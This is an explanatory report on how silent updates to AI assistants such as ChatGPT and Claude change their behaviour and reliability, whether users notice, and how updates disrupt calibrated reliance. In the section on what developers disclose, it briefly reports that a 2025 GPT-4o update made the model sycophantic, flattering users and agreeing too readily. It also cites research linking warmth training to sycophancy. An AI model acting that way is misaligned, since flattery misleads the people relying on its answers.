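# Telling users that an updated AI model now behaves differently

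## What an update changes and what a user needs to know

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are online services that run on the provider's computers. The provider can change them at any time, so a person who opens the app on Tuesday may get a different system from Monday's under the same name. Here, an update means any change by the provider that alters how such a product behaves. Updates are frequent. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company made five major updates to one model, GPT-4o, in about a year without changing its name.

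People who use an assistant for a while learn what it does well and where to double-check it. An update can make those habits wrong, so that people trust the new version too much or too little. The practical problem is how to tell them about the change so that they rely on the new version as much as its performance justifies.

### The parts that can change under one name

The language model is only one part of the product. The model's weights are the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine what text it produces for a given input. Further training changes the weights, and so does quantization, which stores them at lower precision to save memory. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a survey of how providers document changes, describes one hosting company that serves the open model gpt-oss-120b at a published precision and another that serves it without disclosing the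 precision.

A provider can also alter a model's personality without changing its weights by editing the system prompt, a text in ordinary language that the provider puts in front of every conversation. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of these prompts, counts 12 dated releases for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet line, with an average of 1,319 words added or removed at each step. In January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by editing its system prompt, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

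Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the provider also sets how much of it they do by default. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered two of ChatGPT's thinking levels because users seemed to prefer faster responses. It also lowered the Extended level by mistake, so people who had chosen that level for more depth got less reasoning than before for more than three weeks, until OpenAI fixed the error on 4 February.

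Routing determines which model answers a request. The "auto" setting in GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, picks among several companies' models based on the difficulty of the request and which models are available. GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) warns that this set of models will change over time. Users can hover over a response to see which model produced it. Routing changes can also depend on the user's subscription. In December 2025, Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had stopped automatically sending harder ChatGPT questions from free users and subscribers to its low-cost Go plan to a reasoning model, though they could still select that model by hand.

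Safety filters are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the same GPT-5 model behaves differently on Microsoft's Azure service than on OpenAI's own programming interface, because Azure turns on a content filter by default that OpenAI's interface lacks. Tools such as web search, file reading and editing windows can also change. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it also removed canvas, a workspace for writing and code, from that model.

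A model's name gives users little help in telling whether the model has changed. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the identifier "deepseek-chat" while the system behind it went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. One name can also cover two systems at the same time. In August 2026, according to 9to5Mac, OpenAI put a revised GPT-5.6 Sol into ordinary ChatGPT conversations but left the old GPT-5.6 Sol running in its Work and Codex products. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* explain that when "GPT-6" arrived in ChatGPT that October, most paying customers got a model named Sol and free users got one named Luna. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model that does not change after release. Software developers can often request one, but people using a chat window usually can't.

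A silent update is one that the provider does not tell users about. Abraham and Bucknall score more strictly, counting a change as silent unless the provider ties it to a named version and an effective date. A line such as "various improvements" would fail this test.

### Behaviour and reliability

Knowing which part changed is useful to an engineer, but a user needs to know how the change affects the answers. Behaviour and reliability are easy to confuse here. Behaviour is how the assistant responds, including its tone, the length and layout of its answers, and what it refuses. Reliability is how often it is right, and on which subjects.

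In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". Judging by that description, this changed the model's behaviour, and someone who asks for a soup recipe gets the same recipe with fewer teasers. An update can also change reliability. In a hypothetical case, an assistant that used to convert cups to grams correctly gets flour wrong after an update, but still answers in the same friendly wording and neat list. The user would see no sign on the screen that the answers had become less reliable.

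*Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a paper on managing model updates in software built on AI models, lists lower accuracy and more refusals of requests that a service used to handle among the effects of unannounced updates. Users notice a refusal at once, whereas a wrong answer looks like a right one.

The distinction also matters for measurement. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language models safely, defines a simple statistic for drift between consecutive versions:

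D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request drawn at random, and g is the kind of outcome a version produces for it, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request to a human. If 8 requests in 100 get a different kind of outcome after the update, D is 0.08. D does not show whether the new outcomes are better or worse. It also misses changes in the content of an answer when both versions answer, so the flour mistake would score zero. The paper therefore scores correctness separately. A notice to users likewise needs to cover both changes in the kind of outcome and changes in correctness.

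Some updates change both style and performance, and the visible change in style can hide the change in performance. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic tried to make Claude Code, its programming assistant, less wordy by adding a line to the system prompt that capped the text between actions at 25 words and final responses at 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions, meaning cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one got wrong. Engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, and one test showed a 3% drop. The company withdrew the line on 20 April, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The drop was small, but a user who saw shorter replies that week could reasonably have thought that only the style had changed.

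Making a model warmer can make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer, and the rate of wrong answers rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, while scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly held steady (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, 2026). The researchers did this training themselves, so the figure doesn't estimate the effect of any provider's update, but it shows that "we made it friendlier" can be an incomplete description. A system prompt can have a similar effect without retraining. In the study's preprint, the researchers asked two of the models for warmth by system prompt alone, and accuracy fell there too, though less strongly and less consistently (*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, 2025).

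### Trust, reliance and two ways to be wrong

A user's working beliefs about what a system does well and badly are their mental model of it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give this a bare mathematical form: a function that assigns to each possible input a T or an F, according to whether the person trusts the AI to get that input right. Their example is a doctor who uses a program to predict which discharged patients will be back in hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. If the developer then installs a version that errs on elderly patients, her T is in the wrong place, even if the new version is more accurate overall. (The share of the old version's right answers that the new one also gets right is its compatibility.)

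*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, which here means what a person does with the AI's output. It notes that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it.

A customer-service worker might think her drafting assistant gets refund rules wrong a third of the time and still send its drafts unread, because checking them would make her miss her hourly quota of replies. She relies on the assistant almost completely, though she trusts it little. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons other than trust that people rely on a system. A notice that lowered this worker's trust further would not change the replies customers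 receive, but it would look like a success in a survey that measured only trust.

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability on the task at hand. This is demanding because a person can judge an assistant's reliability correctly for spreadsheet formulas and badly misjudge it for tax dates. Recalibration means adjusting trust and reliance to the right level after reliability has changed.

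Reliance can go wrong by accepting too much or by accepting too little. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. As rates:

- over-reliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers
- under-reliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

The denominators need stating because they differ between studies. The formulas in the review's appendix divide by the number of decisions on which the person and the AI disagreed at first, so people must commit to an answer before they see the advice. Most of the 22 experiments use this two-step design, which helpfully separates people who spot a bad answer from people who already had the right one. But people seldom write down their own answer before asking a chatbot, so the simpler rates fit better here.

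Suppose an office worker asks an assistant twenty questions a month, ten about spreadsheet formulas and ten about tax dates. She has learned that it is good at formulas and poor at dates, so she uses every formula unchecked but ignores every date it gives and looks it up herself. Then an update she isn't told about makes the assistant good at dates and poor at formulas, and she keeps the same habits.

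| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas, right and accepted | 9 | 5 |
| Formulas, wrong and accepted | 1 | 5 |
| Dates, right and rejected | 5 | 9 |
| Dates, wrong and rejected | 5 | 1 |
| Over-reliance | 1 of 6 = 17% | 5 of 6 = 83% |
| Under-reliance | 5 of 14 = 36% | 9 of 14 = 64% |

The assistant gets 14 of 20 right in both months, and she accepts 10 of 20 in both months. But she now accepts five wrong formulas instead of one, and looks up nine dates she already had. A notice that gave only overall accuracy would correctly show no change in that figure, but she would not learn from it that the assistant's errors had shifted.

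A general warning to be careful would not help her either. If she reacted by rejecting everything, her over-reliance would fall to zero, but her under-reliance would rise to 100%. She needs to know that the model got worse at formulas and better at dates, and ideally by how much.

The table simplifies real use. People check some answers and use parts of others, and much of what these systems write has no single correct version to score against. Raees and Papangelis say that measures for such output are still badly underdeveloped.

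### The case for telling users, premise by premise

The claim that users should be told when an updated model behaves differently rests on at least seven other claims, each of which could be false. It therefore needs an argument, even though it sounds obvious.

1. Users cannot detect the change alone. If they could, a notice would add little. The Claude Code episode cuts both ways: users complained before Anthropic could reproduce any fault, but the company at first had trouble telling those complaints from the ordinary run of feedback.
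2. The change matters to them. It has to touch something they use the assistant for, with a cost if they get it wrong.
3. The developer knows about the change and states it. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o markedly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had no launch test for that, did not announce the update proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle, and later admitted that its release notes had said too little.
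4. Users see the statement. A page on a help site reaches only those who visit it.
5. They understand it. "We lowered the default reasoning effort" has to become "check its harder answers more carefully" in the reader's head.
6. They act on it. When Anthropic lowered that default in Claude Code in March 2026, it explained why in a dialog inside the product, then added startup notices and a visible selector so that people could change it back. Most stayed on the lower setting. Perhaps it suited them, or perhaps they clicked past the notices; the company's account does not settle which, and it restored the higher default in April after complaints.
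7. They adjust by the right amount, and on the right tasks. The office worker who stops using the assistant altogether has seen the notice, understood it and acted on it, and is still badly calibrated.

The first two premises decide whether anyone needs a notice. The other five decide whether it works, and users can be lost at each step. If the developer does state the change, and 80% of users get through each of the four remaining steps, about 41% get through all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If only one user in twenty sees the notice, at most one in twenty can adjust because of it, however well it is written. Effort spent on the other steps is mostly wasted until the weakest one is fixed.

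The following sections test the premises against experiments, few of which showed real users a notice about a changed AI model. Raees and Papangelis found that most research on reliance looks at one-off interactions and that little of it follows people while a system's performance changes. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from related fields, such as security warnings, drug labels and ordinary software release notes, and how far it applies to AI updates has to be judged case by case.

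## Whether people notice a change that nobody announces

The first premise in the case for telling users is that they cannot detect a change on their own, even though regular users see the system's answers every day. In the most direct experiment on this question, participants did no better than chance, though they used a face-recognition search tool rather than a chatbot.

### Two face-recognition models swapped at random

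Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, used a copy of the search page of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying people in American Civil War portraits. A user submits a portrait, the software returns a ranked list of similar faces, and the user decides whether any of them shows the same person. The researchers recruited 252 people through Prolific, a site for paid online studies, and gave each of them eight searches. For each search, the software randomly picked one of two Microsoft models, from 2017 and 2021, without telling the participant which.

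At the same settings, the old model returned an average of 378 faces per search and the new one returned 20. In the researchers' own benchmark, the new model also found more of the true matches (76%, against 54% for the old one) and ranked them higher. After every search but the first, participants judged whether the model was the same as in the previous search. They had help that no chatbot user gets, because the screen listed the waiting time, the number of results, whether they had found a match and how accurate they had rated the model, for both searches.

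Across 1,764 of these comparisons, participants were right 48.87% of the time. When the model had changed, they reported a change in 56.98% of cases. When it had stayed the same, they recognised this in only 38.38% of cases and reported a change in the other 61.62%, slightly more often than when it had changed.

Mohanty and colleagues describe their participants as better at identifying changes than at noticing that the model had stayed the same. A simpler reading is that participants tended to answer "different" whether or not the model had changed. The percentages imply that it changed in about 56% of the comparisons, so someone who always answered "different" would have been right more often than the participants were.

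### What a feeling of change is worth

Real updates are rarer than the swaps in this experiment. Suppose that one session in ten follows a real change, and that users perceive changes at the experiment's rates. In 1,000 sessions, that gives:

| | Feels changed | Feels the same | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model changed | 57 | 43 | 100 |
| Model unchanged | 555 | 345 | 900 |
| Total | 612 | 388 | 1,000 |

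A real change precedes 57 of the 612 sessions that feel different (about 9%) and 43 of the 388 that feel the same (about 11%). A user who ignored the feeling and always put the chance of a change at 10% would be no less accurate.

These exact rates will not carry over to ChatGPT. Participants in the experiment answered a question about a change after every search, which encourages people to find one, and ordinary users whom nobody asks would probably raise far fewer false alarms. But because updates are rare, even a much more accurate observer would often be wrong. Suppose 10 of every 100 sessions contained a real change. Someone who noticed 60% of the real changes and imagined one in only 10% of the unchanged sessions would report 6 real changes and 9 false ones, so 40% of their reports would be correct.

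Participants also had little chance to learn how each model normally behaved. They encountered each one only a few times, in random order, whereas a person who has used an assistant every day for six months has far more to compare with. Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge that longer use might improve detection, although their participants got no better over the seven comparisons.

### The cues people used

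The difference between the accuracy ratings that participants had given the two searches predicted their judgments. The direction of the relationship is unclear, because the paper interprets the same coefficient once as lowering the chance of detection and once as raising it. The number of results, the obvious clue, did not predict participants' judgments. Neither did the waiting time, even though the researchers had added a 12-second delay to some searches.

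Those accuracy ratings depended heavily on how a search had gone. On a scale from -100 to 100, ratings were about 24 points higher for each face that a participant judged to be a match and about 7 points lower for each one judged to be a different person. A portrait with no match in the database could therefore make an unchanged model look worse than it had a minute earlier. Chatbot users face the same difficulty, since an assistant will do worse on a harder question even if the model hasn't changed.

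Participants gave the new, better model an average rating of 33.62 and the old one 18.32, without knowing which was which. The gap of about 15 points was clear across 2,016 searches, but it did not help a person notice the change when comparing one search with the next.

The swap also changed what people did. With the new model, they spent 16.7 seconds less on each search, scrolled past 11.6 fewer results and accepted faces as matches more readily. They found 62.64% of the true matches on their list instead of 56.05%. The share of accepted faces that were right barely changed (81.10% against 80.59%), as did the rate of false matches when the list contained no true match. The 62.64% excludes true matches that the model never retrieved, so the person and the tool together probably improved more than that figure suggests.

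Believing that the model had changed made almost no difference to how carefully people checked. Those who believed it scrolled past about two more results, but they compared no more faces and took no longer, perhaps because they had only a vague sense that something was different and didn't know what to check.

### Ten users who knew there was a new model

In April 2023 the real Civil War Photo Sleuth added the new model beside the old one, with a button to switch between them. Mohanty and colleagues asked ten active users to investigate ten photographs each over two weeks and keep a diary. The study shows how experienced users interpret a change when they are told only that the model is "new". Because they were told this, it can't show whether they would have noticed the change on their own.

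The users preferred the new model for 54 photographs and the old one for 27, and chose both for the other 19. Their explanations contradicted one another. One user thought the new model was better at matching eyes, ears and mouths, while another trusted the old one to use a wider range of features, from beard style to cheeks. Two found the old model slower, although both models took the same time to retrieve results. Another suspected that the new model was also using words attached to the photographs, and one saw little difference between the models.

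The researchers call such home-made explanations folk theories. They matter because people act on them. For example, a user who believes that the new model reads captions may trust a match for a reason unrelated to the face. These users had long experience and could compare both versions side by side, whereas someone using a chat window usually has only the current version and a memory of the old one.

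### Changes in chatbots

Research on chatbots has mostly measured how much the systems change, not whether anyone notices. The best-known early example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. One test asked the models whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half were. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

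The June version of GPT-4 called nearly every number composite (not prime), so it was right about almost all the composite numbers and wrong about almost all the primes. A user who asked only about composite numbers would have thought it excellent. The June version had also stopped writing out its steps even when asked to, and its average answer shrank from 638.3 characters to 3.9. An attentive user would almost certainly have noticed this, but it would not have told them which answers were now wrong. Chen and colleagues requested two dated versions by name, so they already knew there was a difference to look for.

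Even an unchanged model gives varying answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) highlights a result from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, in which the same version gave different answers to repeated questions 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Without such a baseline, nobody can tell from one surprising answer whether the model has changed.

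*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) came closer to an ordinary user's experience by using the consumer chat windows. Twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations the same two sets of questions. They scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by recent US presidents and 15 imagined reforms, and gave a confidence rating and a short comment for each. Every run used a new temporary chat so that earlier conversations could not affect the answers. Over the 30 days, he found three changes that shifted the answers and left little or no trace in the interface.

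The change at the French developer Mistral has the clearest cause. On 27 September its interface renamed the incognito mode "Temporary chat", and a day later the separate Think option disappeared. Mistral confirmed in its release notes that it was moving accounts to a merged product in phases, but its documentation does not identify the model behind the new Think mode. From that day the average comment on a presidential action grew from 30.8 characters to 89.5, the chatbot's stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, and its scores became milder. A regular user might well have noticed the longer comments, but could not have told from a renamed menu item that the judgments had become more cautious.

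Vasilyev inferred the cause of the change in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. He asked the Claude models every day for their knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data ends. Sonnet usually answered January 2026, but on six days between 18 and 24 September it answered August 2026. On those same six days, its comments were about 16% longer, and it judged the reforms to be weaker and less contested. On 22 September, it answered January 2026 again, and its comment length and contestedness ratings returned to their usual levels for that day. Vasilyev concludes that a different model or configuration was probably running under the same name. A model's report of its own cutoff is weak evidence alone, but the match with the other changes makes his explanation plausible. Users would have seen the changed cutoff only if they had thought to ask the chatbot about itself.

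Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral on five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September, at both of the effort settings that Vasilyev tested, and nobody outside Anthropic knows why. The share of presidential actions that it scored at zero, meaning no material long-run effect, rose from 0.3% to 8.0% at the lower setting and from 2.5% to 14.3% at the higher one. Comments with words such as "uncertain" or "contested" became about twice as common. The episode ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic published no revision to Opus 5's system prompt that month, the model's comments kept their usual length, and its reported cutoff stayed the same, so the change was visible only in its judgments.

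Vasilyev picked out those five days after looking at the data, which exaggerates the contrast, so he also compared all the days before 22 September with all the days from then on. 11 of 12 measures still differed by more than chance would explain. In all three cases, he could establish that behaviour had changed only by asking identical questions sixty times and running statistical tests. None of the cases shows an assistant getting better or worse, because there is no correct score for a president's decision.

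A single user has little evidence of whether a chatbot has changed. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tested xAI's chatbot Grok 4 on a prompt about ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025, scores from the web version ranged from 10 to 92, with an average of 33.2. Two weeks later, with no documented version change, they were all between 70 and 75, which the paper describes as consistently high validation of the pseudo-science. The average score through the programming interface stayed at 24.8. A person who asked the web version once each time could have received answers that scored 72 on both occasions and concluded that nothing had changed.

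### Complaints from heavy users

The claim that users cannot tell is harder to defend for programmers who work with an assistant for hours a day. They know the tool well, and they quickly discover a bad answer when the code fails to run. On several occasions, they have complained before the provider gave an explanation.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident log, describes two bugs that lowered the quality of some Claude answers. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September 2025, and its impact grew from 29 August. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. The company thanked users for detailed reports that helped it find both, but it began investigating only in early September, about four weeks after the first bug appeared. This suggests that a fault affecting few requests can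 last for weeks even with a large, vocal user base.

The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 are better documented. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported them on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic published its account. The most widely shared evidence was an analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. It found that between late February and early March, Claude went from reading several files before each edit to editing almost at once, and it attributed this to a reduction in the model's thinking. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she was probably misreading part of the data, because Anthropic had only stopped displaying the full reasoning.

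Anthropic then traced the complaints to three changes. The lowered reasoning default and the limit on wordiness were deliberate, but the third change was a bug, introduced on 26 March. It affected a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The feature instead cleared reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working but lost track of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Users described Claude as forgetful and repetitive, noticing a change that Anthropic did not know it had made. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

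They were less reliable about what had changed. The software developer Willison (2026) observed that the complaints were based on real problems, but that the models themselves were not to blame. The episode also mixes silent changes with an announced one, the lower reasoning default, though Nolan reports that many users complained the company had not highlighted it. Some of the people who seemed to notice that change may have read about it first.

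Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, increased around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025. In a forum post titled *Codex is rapidly degrading*, one user said they had written over 300,000 lines of solid code with it in August but could not isolate a single persistent bug more than a month later. OpenAI assigned a team to investigate full time for a week. According to OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), the team found no large fault that would explain a steady decline.

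OpenAI did find small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-answer affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. When a conversation grew too long, Codex replaced it with a summary, and accuracy fell each time this happened within a session. More sessions were reaching that point than before, and people were connecting more outside tools. Users also reported that tasks took longer, although OpenAI measured faster response times overall.

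Part of the perceived decline may therefore have come from changes in how people used Codex. The user with 300,000 lines of code was asking it to find faults in a far bigger project than the one he had started with. Codex would look worse on the bigger project even if its ability had not changed.

A complaint can be correct even if the provider does not confirm it. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer Fitch traces a fault that shipped in Codex on 1 October 2025 to a security measure. The measure changed some of the settings that Codex passed to programs it launched, so they behaved differently than they did in the user's own terminal, with no obvious error message. By his account, the fault was still there when OpenAI published its findings on 31 October, and he reported the cause on 8 January 2026. The fault could explain some of the complaints made after it shipped, but not those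 from September.

Providers may also be unsure during an episode whether performance has dropped. On 15 May 2026 OpenAI began investigating reports that GPT-5.5 was performing worse for some users. The same day its chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the team on X for taking such reports seriously, while joking that the answer is sometimes that people have got used to the magic and want more (Altman, 2026). OpenAI applied a fix within hours and closed the incident on 17 May, according to the copy of its status log in Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026). The log contains no description of what went wrong, so people who had complained could not tell from it whether OpenAI had fixed the fault they had noticed.

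Users who suspect a change have no good way to check. In the forum thread *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, one participant suspected that OpenAI had shortened the model's reasoning to save computing power, but admitted that this might be pure speculation. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider in their sample that publishes enough information for an outsider to verify which model is answering.

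These cases weaken the premise that users cannot detect a change on their own, but only for some users and some changes. Heavy users as a group can notice a marked decline when their work exposes the model's mistakes, though they usually take days or weeks and often misidentify the cause. A provider that receives hundreds of reports can look for a sudden rise in them, even if each report is weak evidence. An individual user has only their own experience to go on. People who miss a change don't complain about it, so complaints don't show how many people missed it.

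Complaints are also a poor guide to whether users notice improvements. The office worker who ignores her assistant's tax dates would never find out that they had become reliable, and she would have no bad answer to complain about.

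## When a better model leaves its user worse off

Many of the changes that users don't notice do them no harm, and a provider that announced every one would make the few important ones hard to find. The second premise, that the change matters to the user, therefore needs its own test. Even an update that makes an assistant more accurate overall can matter, because its remaining mistakes may be on questions where users had stopped checking the answers.

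In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a doctor trusts a program's predictions for elderly patients and no longer checks them. The program is right about 95% of all patients before an update and 98% afterwards. If a fifth of her patients are elderly and all the new version's errors fall on them, it is wrong about one in ten elderly patients.

### Counting the old successes that survive

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if programs built for the old version still work with the new one. Bansal and colleagues turn this idea into a compatibility score for AI models:

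C(h₁, h₂) = Σₓ A(x, h₁(x)) · A(x, h₂(x)) ÷ Σₓ A(x, h₁(x))

In this formula, x is one case in a test set, h₁ is the old model, and h₂ is the new one. h₁(x) is the old model's answer to that case. A(x, u) equals 1 if u is the right answer to x and 0 otherwise, and Σₓ adds over all cases. The expression before the division sign counts the cases that both versions get right, and the one after it counts the cases that the old version got right. C is 1 if the update brings no new errors and 0 if the new version fails every case the old one got right.

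Two updates with the same accuracy can have very different scores. Suppose that the old model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and that a developer can choose between two updates that each answer 850 correctly:

| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Old successes lost | 20 | 120 |
| Old failures repaired | 70 | 170 |
| Right answers in total | 850 | 850 |
| Compatibility | 780 ÷ 800 = 97.5% | 680 ÷ 800 = 85% |

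A user who knows the old model perfectly would leave its 800 right answers unchecked and look up the other 200. If she keeps this habit after the update, she will miss 20 new errors with update A and 120 with update B. She will also look up answers that are now correct, 70 with update A and 170 with update B. Either update could save her 50 checks per 1,000 questions, but only after she learns where the new errors are.

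Real users know their assistants less well than the perfectly informed user does. Before her update, the office worker with the spreadsheet formulas accepted 9 of every 14 right answers and 1 of every 6 wrong ones. The next table compares her with the perfectly informed user and with someone who accepts everything. It assumes that all three keep their habits after the update and accept the lost and repaired answers as often as they accepted other answers of the same kind.

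| Wrong answers accepted per 1,000 questions | Old model | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the old model perfectly | 0 | 20 | 120 |
| Office worker | 33 | 35 | 82 |
| Accepts everything | 200 | 150 | 150 |

More generally, an update increases the number of wrong answers that a user accepts if

a × successes lost > b × failures repaired

where a is the share of right answers that the user accepts and b is the share of wrong ones (their over-reliance). Update B harms anyone who accepts wrong answers less than 71% as readily as right ones. For update A the threshold is 29%, so it harms only people who were already good at telling the old model's mistakes from its successes.

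The people who know a system best therefore have the most to lose from an update, while newcomers have no habits to unlearn and get a better model. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), a paper on how updates can leave users with outdated beliefs, likewise describes the problem as most acute for people who were familiar with a system and confident in it.

The new model's accuracy also limits how many unexpected errors it can make. A version that is right 98% of the time can make at most 20 per 1,000 questions. Unexpected errors therefore matter less on tasks where models approach perfect scores, unless a single error is very harmful.

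### A game with an assistant called Marvin

Bansal and colleagues tested the argument with workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In each round of a game, the worker saw a box-like object, which an AI assistant called Marvin labelled defective or not defective. The worker could accept the label, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing.

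Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who always accepted Marvin's answers would break even on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). The researchers assigned the true labels at random, so workers couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves. They could make money only by working out when Marvin failed. The errors followed a rule based on visible features. For example, Marvin might fail on every object that was both blue and square.

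The game lasted 150 rounds, and Marvin's accuracy rose to 85% after the first 75. For one group of workers, the rule for when Marvin made errors stayed the same. For a second group, the rule became narrower, so that Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. A third group got a new rule that made Marvin mislabel objects it had previously labelled correctly. The third group then scored lower than workers whose Marvin had never changed, even though the updated Marvin was more accurate. Compatible updates raised scores. The disruption was temporary, and scores levelled off again as the game went on.

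The payments made this result likely. A worker who knew the rule perfectly would earn an average of 3.2 cents a round before the update (0.8 × 4) and 3.4 cents after learning the new rule (0.85 × 4). Over the remaining 75 rounds, the better Marvin could earn that worker at most 15 cents more, less than the penalty for a single unexpected error. The researchers chose a heavy penalty to imitate high-stakes work such as medicine. With a smaller penalty, workers might have earned more with the more accurate but incompatible Marvin.

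The game also made Marvin's errors easy to learn. Workers saw the result of every decision immediately, whereas a chatbot user may not discover for months that a tax date was wrong. In the full version of their paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues show that workers learned when Marvin erred more easily if the rule involved fewer features and his errors were not random. A chatbot's errors follow no such simple rule, and it can answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next.

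### Training a model to keep its old successes

A developer could avoid the problem by building updates that bring few new errors, but ordinary training does not do this. Bansal and colleagues trained simple programs on 200 examples, then trained replacements on 5,000. The programs predicted whether a convict would reoffend, whether a patient would die in hospital, or whether a borrower would default. The replacements were always better on average, but their compatibility, the share of the old program's correct predictions that the replacement also got right, ranged from 40% to 76%. The lowest figure was for a program that predicted hospital deaths. Commercial updates start from much stronger models, so these percentages are a poor guide to their compatibility.

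Training works by minimising a penalty for wrong answers, called the loss. The researchers added a second penalty that applies only to new errors:

L_c = L + λ_c · D, where D = 1(h₁(x) = y) · L

L is the new model's ordinary loss on a case x, and it grows as the model gives less probability to the true answer y. 1(h₁(x) = y) equals 1 if the old model got the case right and 0 otherwise, so D is zero wherever the old model was wrong. The developer sets λ_c, the weight of the extra penalty. If λ_c is 1, a mistake on a case the old model got right counts twice as much as the same mistake on a case it got wrong.

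Raising λ_c made the replacements more compatible. They lost little accuracy over roughly the first half of the range, but noticeably more beyond that. Two other versions of the penalty, which trained the new program to imitate the old one's probabilities, performed worse. For language models, *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) describes MUSCLE, an add-on proposed in 2024 that reduced the number of lost answers by up to 40%. Most of the losses would still remain, and users would need to know about them.

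### Losses between recent language models

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public test questions and found both gains and losses in every update. They put each question to each model 50 times because a single right or wrong answer may be luck. A question counted as reliably better or worse if its share of right answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and chance was an unlikely explanation. When they randomly shuffled the answers between versions, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no reliable changes at all.

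| Update and test | Average score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5, graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5, hard mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5, following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol, graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol, hard mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
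| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol, following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

The move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 improved all three averages, but the model got reliably worse at between 5% and 8.3% of the questions. These rates are probably higher than an ordinary user would see, because Xu and Wu picked tests on which the models were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They rejected several popular tests because the models answered most of the questions correctly either almost every time or almost never.

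Their study also shows that the same loss can matter to one user and not to another. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for following instructions dropped by 3.9 points, but by only 0.04 points when the scoring program ignored small formatting differences. Someone reading the answer in a chat window would hardly care about those differences, but a company whose software expects an exact format would have more failures.

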